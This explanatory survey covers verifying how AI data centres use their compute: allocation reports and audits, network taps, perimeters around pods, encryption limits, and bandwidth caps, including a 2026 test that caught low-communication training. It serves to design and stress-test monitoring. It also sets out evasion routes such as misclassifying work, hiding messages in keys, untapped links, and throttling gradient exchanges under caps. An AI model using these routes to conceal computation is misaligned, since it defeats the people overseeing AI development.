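Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly publish how they divide their computing among different uses, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Their plan has four steps, and starts with a database of everything the company's chips do. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time window and the GPU-hours used, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. The rest depends on the work:

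| Work | Who is responsible | What it used | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it, if any |
| Serving customers | Customer's API key or login | Model, tokens and, if kept, the transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Internal API key | Model, tokens and, if kept, the transcript | Whether it feeds into training; research jobs it launched |
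| Monitoring for misuse | Owner of the monitor | Model, tokens and, if kept, the transcript | The work it monitors |

An auditor could check many of these entries against one another. In Dean and Larsen's sample log, which uses illustrative numbers, one customer uses 41 million tokens and 310 GPU-hours, or about 37 tokens a second for each chip. At 2,000 tokens a second each, the accelerators in the example data centre would produce 41 million tokens in less than 6 GPU-hours. If its operator filed such an entry, the auditor would want to know whether the customer had used an unusually slow model or the other 304 GPU-hours had gone to something else. A boundary recorder would help by giving the auditor a token count independent of the operator's log.

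In the second step, the company adds up the hours and classifies the work. A new chip may do several times as much computing in an hour as an old one, so Dean and Larsen convert everything to a common unit, such as hours on an H100. The conversion rate can change the result. Suppose a company trains for 1,000 hours on new chips and serves customers for 1,000 hours on H100s. If it counts each new chip as three H100s, training took 75 per cent of its computing. If it counts each as two, the share is 67 per cent.

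Classifying the jobs is harder. Dean and Larsen want people and AI systems to sort them into "capabilities" work and everything else. Capabilities work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It covers experiments on algorithms and data, preparing data, training stronger models, and using existing models for any of these. They admit they have no precise definition.

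In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say a definition has to meet these conditions: restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their projects to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these conditions, but Westover and Sheffield exempt some work so that companies can use the remaining computing for safety and the public keeps access to models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than exempt capabilities work by mistake.

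The company also estimates how much of its computing was idle, such as spare machines and new racks not yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's example, the result is:

- 64 per cent for capabilities research and development;
- 19 per cent for serving customers;
- 2 per cent for customer traffic that the company also uses for training;
- 4 per cent for classifiers that look for misuse;
- 4 per cent for other research and development;
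- 7 per cent idle.

Including the traffic used for training, capabilities work therefore takes 66 per cent, or 132,000 accelerators at the example data centre. In a second version, which shows the effect of pacing, capabilities work falls to 20 per cent, or 40,000 accelerators, while serving customers rises to 51 per cent. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a stricter cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any given detail of the plan.

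The third step is a public report, perhaps every two weeks. Besides the percentages, it gives the conversion ratios, the methods, the likely error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that the company classified as something other than capabilities work. The company picks these at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the computing in that category went to capabilities work, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects is misclassified is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If only a fiftieth did, the chance is 45 per cent. Readers would still have to recognise a misclassified project from the company's own description.

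Dean and Larsen would first put the report in the safety framework that SB 53, a Californian law, requires large developers to publish. They want to move the report as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. Executives who had to answer for the figures might then do a lot of checking themselves.

In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the report. Lifland divides this into two checks, that the computing the auditor can see matches the claimed allocation and that there is no hidden use elsewhere. The first is roughly subgoal 1A, and the second covers 2A and 2B.

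Dean and Larsen themselves argue that the basic four steps would not withstand the pressure of an actual slowdown. They are particularly worried about companies misclassifying capabilities work and running it on outside computing, because both can happen without anyone deciding to lie. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system and is not based on a trial audit.

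Even so, 6 per cent is a large margin for some purposes. If it means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, it comes to 12,000 accelerators at the example data centre, and a company that reported 15 per cent for capabilities work might be using 21. A margin of that size would be good enough to confirm a fall from 66 per cent to 20, but of little use for checking the example's 4 per cent for other research, since the possible error is larger than the category itself.

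### Three difficult kinds of API record

Some customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers. The log then contains the customer's key, the model and the number of tokens, but no transcript. An auditor can see that a customer used 41 million tokens, but cannot tell whether a law firm was checking contracts or a company cooperating with the provider was generating training data for it.

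The boundary record does not solve this, because a hash is useful only while somebody still has the data behind it. *A system overview* requires the prover to store the traffic, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as the verifier may ask for it, which conflicts with a promise to delete it. The agreements could be changed so that the data stay sealed inside the data centre until the audit is over, though hospitals and banks may refuse. Software could instead label each request before the provider deletes it, but nobody could check the label afterwards. An auditor who shared Westover and Sheffield's preference could count unexplained traffic as capabilities work, which would give the company a reason to limit such traffic.

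Internal use raises a different problem because the company is its own customer. Its staff use models to write code and run evaluations, and training often requires a model to generate many attempts at a task for the company to grade. Dean and Larsen classify this computing by its purpose, so the log has to link each internal request to the research jobs it launched. These links matter even more for a rule that delays a company's internal use of a new model. Lifland points out that a company could get round the delay by having a publicly released model do its research and bringing back the results, or by using another company's model. An auditor therefore has to follow work through the public API as well as inside the company.

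Customer traffic can also change category after the company has reported it. Suppose the operator of the example data centre serves a customer in March and trains on the exchange in September. The March report was correct when the company published it, but some of the traffic it counted as customer service later helped to build a new model. This traffic could be substantial, since 2 per cent of the accelerators at that site could produce nearly 10 trillion tokens in two weeks. Dean and Larsen's log has a field for traffic that feeds into training, including text that the company paraphrases first. To keep the field accurate, the company would have to add dated corrections without overwriting the original entry. AI Futures Project prefers a simpler rule for companies that must devote a minimum share to customers. They should agree not to train on customers' data at all, and not to buy data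 that AI has generated elsewhere.

### How much detail to ask for

Proposals often include two simple claims, one about the total number of operations used to train a model and the other about the share of computing that goes to inference. A verifier can check both without reading any customer's messages. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing among the properties that a verifier could check today or in the near future.

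The total computing used for training has become harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, took 90 to 99 per cent of training computing. Developers now rely much more on later stages and on data that other models generate. Suppose a rule forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ on the run itself and 3 × 10²⁵ on generating data for it. The developer has broken the rule only if generating the data counts towards the total, which would then be 1.1 × 10²⁶. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends counting all the computing that goes into the project.

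The inference share has a similar weakness, since a company could report 80 per cent inference while using much of that inference to build its next model. A rule about inference for outside customers avoids this problem, but it requires evidence of who received the answers.

In *A system overview*, Cankaya argues more broadly that such totals are insufficient because they contain little information about the rules that rival states might care about most. The operator of the example data centre could truthfully report that 150,000 accelerators were doing inference for outsiders, whether they were serving an approved model to schools or helping a group prepare cyberattacks. Cankaya considers forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to catch, because the hardware, the weights and the amount of computing may all be as declared. A system that could catch this could also catch unapproved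 models and secret training. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, or single run of data through the model. Producing one token normally takes at least one forward pass.

Two weeks of streamed answers from the example data centre, at 80 gigabytes a second, would fill about 97 petabytes if the operator kept every message as sent. The records would include customers' private conversations, and there would be far too many for people to read, so software would have to screen a sample. Cankaya thinks companies and governments will accept the monitoring equipment only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. He also asks readers whether he is attempting too much.

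A record can be detailed even if little of it is disclosed. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the public sees half a dozen percentages, while the auditor can look at individual jobs. In Cankaya's, the verifier sees even less of the traffic itself. The prover gives it hashes and a manifest, which lists what each stretch of traffic is supposed to contain. For example, the prover might state in one line that the hashes between two given times cover the answer to a particular request. The verifier can have any line checked against the hashes in the auditing environment, so it does not have to take the manifest on trust.

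## Choosing where to tap the network

The verifier can check a manifest only against traffic a tap has recorded. If the operator of the example data centre sends a forbidden model's answers over a cable without a tap, every hash the verifier holds will still match the manifest. Designers therefore have to choose which cables to tap and what kind of device to use.

### Three networks in one building

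The front-end network connects the accelerators to the outside world. It carries customers' requests and the model's answers, along with the operator's logins, training scripts and diagnostic readings. The storage network connects the servers to the machines that hold files. Servers load model weights over it, and training jobs use it to read data and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the partly trained weights. The compute network connects the accelerators to one another. It carries gradients during training and, during inference, the intermediate results that accelerators exchange when several share one model. Front-end traffic is north-south, and the other two kinds are east-west.

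| Tapped network | What a tap can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end | Requests, answers, commands and files that enter or leave | Work whose results stay inside |
| Storage | Which weights and data the servers loaded, and when they saved checkpoints | Undeclared extra use of a model that is already loaded |
| Compute | Gradients and intermediate results that identify a particular computation | Exchanges between chips that never reach the tapped cable |

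Cankaya would start with the front-end network, where a small amount of traffic contains both the operator's instructions and the results. He would add storage taps next, because they show which model and data the machines were using.

The last entry in the table follows from how the networks are arranged. Accelerators sit in servers, servers in racks, and racks in larger blocks called pods. An answer to a customer has to pass through all these levels to leave the building, so a tap at the top will capture it. But two accelerators in the same rack can exchange gradients without using a cable between racks, so a tap on those cables would miss the exchange. A pod can contain more than 9,000 of Google's own AI chips, and Cankaya points out that a whole frontier training run could take place inside one without crossing a tap between pods. He expects that a single rack of Nvidia's planned NVL576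 system could pre-train what counted as a frontier model in April 2026.

Moving the taps closer to the chips reduces the blind spot but produces far more data. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on the links between accelerators or servers would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to record a random sample or process the data as they arrive. Auditors would then have to work out from these fragments whether the cluster ran only the declared code, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

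Some data centres also run front-end and storage traffic through the same switches. Inspectors tapping a shared cable can tell the two apart only by the packet labels, which the prover's equipment writes. If each network has its own cables, inspectors can tell them apart by following the cables.

### A perimeter around a pod, a cluster or the whole site

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes the general approach as drawing a perimeter around a group of untrusted machines and allowing only monitored links to cross it. For inference, the perimeter can be as small as one pod of a few hundred accelerators. Such a pod can hold a complete copy of a model, so the heavy traffic between chips stays inside and the tap handles only tokens, files and commands.

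With 256 accelerators in each pod, the example data centre would have about 780 such perimeters, with less than one gigabit a second going out across each. The operator would have to disconnect the compute cables between pods or let the verifier tap them as well, so that a large training run could not spread unnoticed across the site. Capping the bandwidth between pods serves a similar purpose, and MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes network taps as more involved than a cap.

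Declared training doesn't fit into small perimeters, because accelerators in many pods have to exchange gradients. The perimeter must surround the whole training cluster, or the taps must handle traffic on the compute and storage networks. An operator that declares 150,000 accelerators for inference and 50,000 for training could put about 590 small perimeters around the inference pods and one large perimeter around the training cluster. The verifier would then have direct evidence that the 150,000 inference accelerators were not working together on a training run.

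A single perimeter around the site gives no such evidence, but it is the simplest to build. All traffic with the outside passes through a few fibres, and the verifier doesn't need to understand the networks behind them. However, Cankaya and colleagues expect that a single device at the boundary would have to track too many open connections at once, and suggest dividing the work among many devices, perhaps one for each pod.

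### Splitting the light or passing the traffic on

One way to tap an optical fibre is with a passive glass splitter. The simplest kind is two fibres with their cores fused together, so that a fixed share of the light passes into the second fibre and on to the recorder. The splitter adds no delay and can't alter the traffic. It also contains no chip in which someone could hide a malicious circuit, so both sides can inspect it easily.

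However, the light that goes to the recorder no longer reaches the intended receiver. Engineers measure such losses in decibels (dB), on a logarithmic scale. A splitter that diverts 10 per cent of the light weakens the main signal by

−10 × log₁₀(0.9) ≈ 0.46 dB,

plus a little more at the joints. The recorder gets a signal 10 dB weaker than the original, or one tenth of the power. By Cankaya's calculations, the links between pods can usually afford this, because they use single-mode fibre, which has a very thin core and carries light a long way. Many shorter links inside pods use multimode fibre, which has a wider core and works with cheaper lasers. These links could give up at most 5 per cent of their light, and only if the operator ran each cable directly from one machine to the other without the usual patch panels.

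Real networks may tolerate less extra signal loss than the specifications suggest. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres showing that received light varied widely between links, and concludes that even half a decibel of extra loss would noticeably increase failures across a large fleet. A brief fault on one link can interrupt a training run that depends on every link. According to *A system overview*, Amodo is investigating whether passive splitting works at current link speeds under realistic conditions.

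An active tap receives the traffic, turns it into electrical signals and sends it on. Unlike a splitter, it can therefore change the timing of packets and clean the fields in which a prover might hide messages. But it also delays the traffic, and if it fails, the link goes down. Cankaya recommends active taps for the front-end network, where customers already wait 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token and won't notice a slight delay. He prefers passive taps for the compute network, where delays would slow down the accelerators.

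The operator will still care about reliability at the front end. The data centre in Cankaya's example produces 35 trillion tokens a day, which would bring in about $69 million at his price of $2 per million tokens. If the taps stopped all traffic for an hour, the operator would lose nearly $3 million. Cankaya expects spare components to keep this risk low, since data centres already depend on network equipment more complicated than a tap.

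Copper cables connect machines up to a few metres apart, mostly within a rack. They can't be split passively, so a tap has to read the signal electronically. Only the maker of a network switch can modify its chips, and it could add an output that copies a sample of the traffic without delaying the original. Engineers could also insert a retimer, which cleans up and repeats the signal. Current retimers add a delay of about 60 nanoseconds per pass, and their makers would also have to add an output for the copy. Cankaya expects either method to be expensive and to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin. As racks grow, more of the traffic between accelerators will move onto copper, so he expects verifiers to depend more on front-end and storage taps.

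### Where encryption ends

Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects ordinary websites, encrypts customers' requests as they cross the internet. A tap can hash encrypted traffic as easily as plain text, but the hash is harder to use later. Encryption mixes in fresh random values, so encrypting the same answer twice produces two different hashes. A prover that had kept only the text of the answer could not reproduce the hash.

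The tap is therefore best placed just inside the point where traffic is decrypted, which may be a site nearer the customer or the gateway inside the data centre. Cankaya's research note treats decryption nearer the customer as typical, which would mean that traffic at the boundary is often already plain text. Cankaya and colleagues assume that decryption happens at the gateway, and place their device between the gateway and the network that distributes requests to the accelerators. Answers pass through the device as plain text before the gateway encrypts them.

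This position works in both cases, but it moves the monitored boundary inside the building and leaves the router and the decrypting gateway outside that boundary. Guards and inspectors must ensure that no cable runs from that equipment to the accelerators without passing through the device.

Some operators also encrypt traffic between the gateway and the accelerators. In that case, Cankaya and colleagues would have the device hash the encrypted traffic while the prover stores the session keys, the temporary keys for each connection. Once a session's keys are no longer in use, the prover can give them to the auditing environment, which decrypts the recorded traffic. They warn that a prover that chooses its own keys could hide messages in them, so the two sides may have to generate the keys jointly.

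Storing keys doesn't work if the operator never has them, as can happen with chips that offer confidential computing. A sealed part of these chips handles data and keys that even the machine's owner can't read. According to Cankaya, the operator could leave the tapped links unencrypted, or an active tap could decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, though this would add complexity and delay. Baker and colleagues suggest releasing the keys only to chips that the prover oversees, if the hardware allows it, and otherwise not using confidential computing in normal operation.

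Cankaya argues that customers need not lose protection, because the taps would record an operator stealing their data. But a recording can expose a theft only after it happens, while encryption can prevent it. The conflict between tapping and encryption currently affects a minority of systems. In April 2026 he found that Nvidia was moving towards encrypted links between accelerators, while Google, Amazon and AMD did not encrypt theirs.

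The problem could become more serious at the best-protected sites. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that his team found a possible obstacle in the encrypted network traffic requirements of Security Level 5, a standard meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The sites where rival governments most want verification are also the most likely to need that protection, so they may be the hardest to tap.

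### How much traffic there is to keep

The example data centre streams 80 gigabytes (640 gigabits) of text a second, which is about 6.9 petabytes a day or 2,500 petabytes a year. The prover would have to keep all of it to be able to produce the data behind any hash.

Cankaya and colleagues do the same calculation for 100,000 accelerators and get half as much data, 40 gigabytes a second or about 1,260 petabytes a year. They use an early 2026 price of €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, so the drives for that year of records would cost about €22.5 million. The example data centre would need €45 million worth, roughly half a per cent of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 1, a site of the same size.

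Cankaya estimates about 600 gigabits a second, close to the example's 640, but uses different assumptions. He assigns 6 servers in a block of 32 to reading prompts and the other 26 to writing answers. The block then produces 385,000 tokens a second, which would be about 300 million for the whole site. That is fewer tokens than in the example, but he allows more data for each one, 250 bytes, which nearly makes up the difference.

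For streamed text, both totals are upper limits, since they assume full load and a separate message for every token. Most of each message is wrapping, so a message with ten tokens would be only slightly longer, at about 236 bytes. Sending ten tokens at a time would therefore cut the traffic to about 9.4 gigabytes a second, or 0.8 petabytes a day. The prover could store even less by keeping only the text and recreating the wrapping when an auditor asked for it. At four bytes a token, a day's answers would be about 140 terabytes before compression.

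The verifier would also need less storage. If the device made a separate 32-byte hash for each single-token message, the verifier would collect about 400 petabytes of hashes a year from the example data centre. One hash for every hundred messages would reduce this to 4 petabytes.

Other kinds of traffic could push the total up again. In Cankaya's tests, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model. If the language model's output is counted as bare text at four bytes a token, a whole site generating images would produce 480 gigabytes a second, six times the figure for streamed text. Image compression would reduce this. The same cables may also carry training data, backups, software and system logs. Cankaya therefore describes his 600 gigabits as the minimum traffic for a site doing as much inference as it can. *A system overview* lists the actual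 mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data centre as an open question.

### What the taps would cost

To allow for this uncertainty, Cankaya prices the front-end taps for a hundred times his estimate, or 60 terabits a second. They would need about 150 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, and 300 optical transceivers, which convert light into electrical signals and back:

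150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000.

That is about 0.01 per cent of the cost of Colossus 1. The taps would cost less if the traffic were closer to his original estimate, so he puts north-south taps at under 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost.

This estimate covers only parts and leaves out installation, guards and the prover's hard drives, which could cost far more than the taps. With ordinary streamed text, the drives for one year of records would cost about fifty times as much as Cankaya's oversized set of taps. If the traffic really were a hundred times greater and the prover had to keep all of it for a year, the drives would cost around €4.5 billion, about half as much as the data centre. The prover would then have to be allowed to delete most of the data quickly, or to keep only what it needed to recreate the data.

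Cankaya calculates the cost of monitoring the networks inside a data centre for a block of 256 accelerators. At the price of Colossus 1, the block itself would cost about $12 million. Recording hashes of all its storage traffic would add 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, or up to about 0.75 per cent if the operator also had to replace transceivers. He assumes that storage links run at 6 per cent of their capacity on average, based on DeepSeek's file system. He also assumes that several blocks can share recorders, which works only if the operator avoids filling all their storage links at once.

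Taps on the compute network would cost about 0.2 per cent if they took random samples from the links between blocks, and up to 1.5 per cent if they were placed deeper in the network. Much of the difference comes from replacing multimode transceivers, which would cost roughly 1 per cent. Choosing suitable transceivers when building the data centre would add only about 0.1 per cent. For the example data centre, the range of 0.2 to 1.5 per cent comes to between $19 million and $140 million, again for parts alone.

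Supply may be a bigger obstacle than price. Each block needs an optical switch to choose which link to sample, so the example data centre would need about 780. Cankaya uses an estimate that the world's AI chips are equivalent to 15 million H100s, which would make about 58,600 blocks. Manufacturers produced about 10,000 such switches in 2023.

### Stock exchanges and lawful interception

Financial markets already use fast taps to watch people who have a reason to hide what they are doing. Deutsche Börse, which runs the German stock exchange, has installed dozens of FPGA devices that copy traders' network traffic and record exactly when each message passed. Rules such as the European Union's MiFID II and the American Consolidated Audit Trail require detailed, accurately timed trading records. Cankaya and colleagues note that such devices handle 10 to 400 gigabits a second with negligible delay,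 and that regulators rely on their records even when someone disputes them. Two of the fastest could handle all the streamed text from the example data centre.

*A system overview* mentions another precedent, lawful interception. Many countries legally require telephone and internet companies to build in a way for authorised agencies to copy a suspect's communications, which has made taps a routine part of large commercial networks.

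Both precedents are stronger evidence that the hardware works than that rivals could use it to monitor each other. An exchange owns the network on which it records traders, and a telephone company helps the police to monitor somebody else. In an AI data centre, the party being monitored owns the building and the cables. A third example, a network card for classified information made by the German company Infodas, is closer to the problem of untrusted equipment. A secure facility configures the card's FPGA after manufacture, so a saboteur at the chip factory can't know which circuit to attack. The card is approved for German, EU and NATO secrets, but it only has to satisfy allied governments.

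### Training spread over several sites

Developers can also train one model in several data centres at once. The link between two such sites leaves both buildings, but it carries the kind of traffic that normally stays on the compute network. Suppose that two sites are training a model with a trillion weights, each correction takes two bytes, and the sites exchange their combined gradients every ten seconds. Each site sends

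2 terabytes ÷ 10 seconds = 200 gigabytes a second, or 1.6 terabits a second.

This is 2.5 times the example data centre's API traffic, and would be 25 times that traffic if the sites exchanged gradients every second.

Hashing all this traffic would be affordable, since four of the FPGAs in Cankaya's estimate could handle 1.6 terabits a second. Storing the original data would be harder, because it would grow by 17 petabytes a day in each direction. The prover could not safely delete the gradients and recalculate them when challenged, because a tiny rounding difference would produce a completely different hash.

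Cankaya proposes random sampling for the links between pods, and the same method could work between sites. Engineers put a passive splitter on every fibre, and an optical switch connects one randomly chosen fibre at a time to a recorder. Because the samples are small, the recorder can store the data as well as a hash. The prover labels each transfer with the job, training step and part of the model it belongs to, so that auditors know which calculation to repeat. Even a small sample is informative, because a set of gradients depends on the whole batch of examples that produced it. The prover also can't predict which transfers the recorder will catch.

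Sampling is much better at catching large secret transfers than small ones. Suppose the recorder captures 0.01 per cent of the traffic in randomly chosen pieces of one megabyte. If a prover sent a one-terabyte model over the link, the recorder would capture, on average, about 100 of its million pieces. But a short answer from a forbidden model would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being captured. The prover could send about 30,000 such answers before the chance of the recorder capturing at least one reached 95 per cent.

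A sampled link therefore leaves a gap in an otherwise complete boundary record. The verifier could close the gap by drawing one perimeter around both sites and putting full recorders on every link that crosses it. Answers sent from one site to the other would then have to pass a recorder before reaching a customer. But this works only if someone also guards the cable between the sites, which may be hundreds of kilometres long, because the prover could hide its own splitter anywhere along it.

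## Limiting bandwidth to separate training from inference

Recording gradients takes a lot of storage, and checking them requires access to the prover's code and data. A verifier that only wants to know whether certain chips are training a large model could instead limit the bandwidth between groups of chips, called pods. Chips within a pod keep their fast connections, while the links between pods become too slow for gradients but stay fast enough for customers' requests and the model's answers. The verifier only needs to know how much data crosses each link, so the prover can keep the data encrypted.

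Network engineers already design for this difference between training and inference, as in Juniper's *Inference Requirements*, a guide from a maker of network equipment.

### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as a "fixed set" of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could work. Each chip in a pod would connect at high speed only to the other chips in the same pod. A protected component would check the connections, and the chips would stop working if someone attached another chip or altered their built-in software. Repairs are a difficulty because chips in large clusters often fail, and engineers would need a way to register replacements without letting a cheat add extra chips.

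In a more flexible version, every chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data with only a limited number of identified partners. A regulator could raise or lower that number later, but so could an attacker who forged the regulator's instructions.

Scher and Thiergart would limit bandwidth in the network equipment rather than in the chips, so the method would work with chips already in use. Inspectors could check the links between pods in person and leave cameras to monitor them. In 2024 they expected the method to take less than two years to develop. However, a government leaving the agreement could restore the fast links almost as easily as it had removed them.

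### Gradients and tokens for one large model

Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin estimate the difference in traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, in the study that MIRI published in July 2026. Suppose that each pod holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. After every step the pods average their gradients, so each pod sends one full set and receives another. At two bytes for each gradient, that is

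671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 terabytes each way.

If a step takes ten seconds, each pod needs about 134 gigabytes a second in each direction.

For inference, suppose that a pod has 72 GPUs, that each handles 10,000 tokens a second, and that each token takes two bytes:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 megabytes a second.

The training traffic is about 93,000 times as large.

These inputs are all round numbers, and step times vary widely. The token rate is near the top of what current hardware achieves with this model, which raises the inference figure. Counting two bytes per token lowers it, because they cover only the token's number in the model's vocabulary. In the example data centre, 72 accelerators would produce 144,000 tokens a second. If each token were streamed with its wrapping, at 200 bytes, they would send 28.8 megabytes a second, twenty times the estimate above. The gradients would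 still be over 4,000 times larger, but an operator under a tight cap would have to send bare tokens out of the pod, at only about 0.3 megabytes a second, and add the wrapping outside.

Scher and Thiergart made a similar calculation in 2024 for Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. Assuming pods of 128 chips and 6.2 seconds per training step, they found that training needed 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, while inference needed only 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less. Their gap is wider mainly because they assumed slower inference, at roughly 310 tokens per second per GPU. As chips and software get faster, inference needs more bandwidth, and a cap that was once high enough may begin to slow service to customers.

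A prover could also divide the model itself between pods, giving each pod a few of its layers. The pods would then pass on the intermediate results for each token, which are much smaller than a full set of gradients. Scher and Thiergart found that with a cap of 125 kilobytes a second, only 12.5 tokens a second would get through, even for a model designed to have unusually small intermediate results. Compressing the results a hundredfold would raise the rate to 1,250 tokens a second, which is still about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

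### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried the method on real hardware. They rented two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, and joined them with a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server sent its network traffic figures to a database every 15 seconds. The published results are mostly five-minute averages.

Two jobs stood in for forbidden training. One continued training an 8-billion-weight version of Llama on web text for 400 steps. The other trained a smaller "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Three permitted jobs answered text prompts and made 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images and five-second video clips.

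| Job | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Either training job | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| Text answers | About 10 kilobytes a second, with brief spikes |
| Images | Bursts of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Video | Bursts further apart, and less traffic than images |

They proposed a limit of one megabyte a second, with a second alarm for any node that sent more than two gigabytes in an hour. All three inference jobs stayed below the one-megabyte limit once the models had loaded, but the image generator came close. Running it at 700 kilobytes a second for an hour would send 2.5 gigabytes and set off the hourly alarm. Scher and Thiergart had worried about images and video for this reason, and suggested keeping most pods to text and supervising the others more closely.

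The experiment shows that a team can build a working monitor from ordinary software, and that standard training far exceeds a bandwidth limit that ordinary inference can stay within. It gives much weaker evidence about commercial data centres. The text model ran on a single node, so the link between nodes carried little besides requests and answers. Large services spread one model over dozens of GPUs in many nodes, so the limit would have to apply to traffic in and out of the whole group. Some services also store the results of reading a prompt and may move them between groups. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this, or the many small research experiments that take up much of an AI company's computing. They say they are fairly confident in their conclusions and less confident in the details.

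### Training that communicates less

The most direct way to train under a bandwidth cap is to exchange gradients less often. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 100 or 500 steps. The groups then average their changes and continue training from the result.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained the Llama model in this way, with one exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The steady stream gave way to long gaps and occasional spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. The monitor still flagged the run because the spikes were far above the limit.

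A prover that knew about the alarm would send the data in each exchange more slowly. At one megabyte a second, sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. The ordinary run, at two gigabytes a second, would have sent its 10 terabytes in about an hour and a half. A hard cap might therefore have slowed this evasion about twentyfold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a hundredfold slowdown as an example of one that would deter cheating.

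The prover could also compress what it exchanges. Scher and Thiergart cite a method that shrank gradients 117-fold without harming performance, though only when adjusting a model that somebody had already trained. They assume, as a rough guess, that a prover could exchange updates a hundred times less often and also make each one a hundred times smaller. For the 671-billion-weight model, each pod would then send 13.4 gigabytes every 1,000 seconds, or

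13.4 megabytes a second,

which is 10,000 times less than ordinary training needs.

Nobody has publicly shown that these savings combine in a model of that size. DiLoCo matched ordinary training with 500 steps between exchanges, on a model of 150 million weights. When other researchers tried it with 1.1 billion weights, performance was slightly worse at 125 steps and worse again at 500. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing's 2026 design for a bandwidth cap, puts the largest public runs of this type at about 10 billion weights. One of those runs reportedly cut its communication about 400-fold. A secret project at 671 billion weights would rely on methods proven only on models a small fraction of that size, but a government might have better methods than the published ones.

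### How tight the cap should be

The three proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand. The table shows the effect of each cap on a pod that holds one copy of the 671-billion-weight model, assuming the pod can compute and communicate at the same time.

| Proposal | Cap in each direction | Slowdown of ordinary training | Slowdown of low-communication training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 125 kilobytes a second | About 1 million times | About 110 times |
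| MIRI | 1 megabyte a second | About 134,000 times | About 13 times |
| Lucid Computing | 125 megabytes a second | About 1,100 times | None |

The comparison is a little unfair to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who chose their limit for two-GPU nodes. Still, any of the caps would stop a prover that trained in the ordinary way, though only the tightest would significantly hinder one using the best low-communication methods.

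Even a hundredfold slowdown may not prevent a large training run at a very large site. By Lucid Computing's figures, a pod of 72 recent GPUs can do about 9 × 10²⁴ training operations a year, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take one pod 11 years. The 150,000 inference accelerators in the example data centre would make about 2,080 such pods, which could finish that run in two days if they worked together perfectly. A 13-fold slowdown would extend this to 25 days, and a 110-fold slowdown to about seven months. Real runs would take longer, since training becomes less efficient when thousands of pods work on separate shares of the data. But a verifier should still set the cap for the whole site, because a prover with more pods can tolerate a greater slowdown.

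A tighter cap interferes more with the operator's inference work. The 2024 cap of 125 kilobytes a second would be too low for the example data centre, where a pod of 128 accelerators needs over 500 kilobytes a second even for bare tokens. Lucid Computing estimates that pods reading large numbers of images could need 30 to 60 megabytes a second, and chose a cap that honest operators would hardly notice.

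Lucid Computing adds two other obstacles to make up for the loose cap, one of which is memory. Training takes several times as much memory as inference because the chips must also hold gradients and other working values. A pod just big enough to serve a model of 6 trillion weights has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, while training a model ten times that size would take about 480 terabytes. Each copy of the larger model would have to spread over at least 36 pods, and the heavy traffic that DiLoCo normally keeps inside a group would have to cross the capped links.

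The other obstacle is a router that sends each incoming request to a random pod. Pods cannot contact one another directly, so a result meant for a particular pod would usually arrive at the wrong one. With both obstacles in place, Lucid Computing estimates that training the larger model would take at least 350 times as much computing as usual. The estimate comes from an analysis by an AI research tool, and no one had built or attacked the design when Lucid Computing published it. The multiple could fall to about 25 if the operator chose which pods each router served, because the operator could put pods with the same part of the model behind the same router. Lucid Computing would therefore have an auditor assign the pods at random and reshuffle them regularly.

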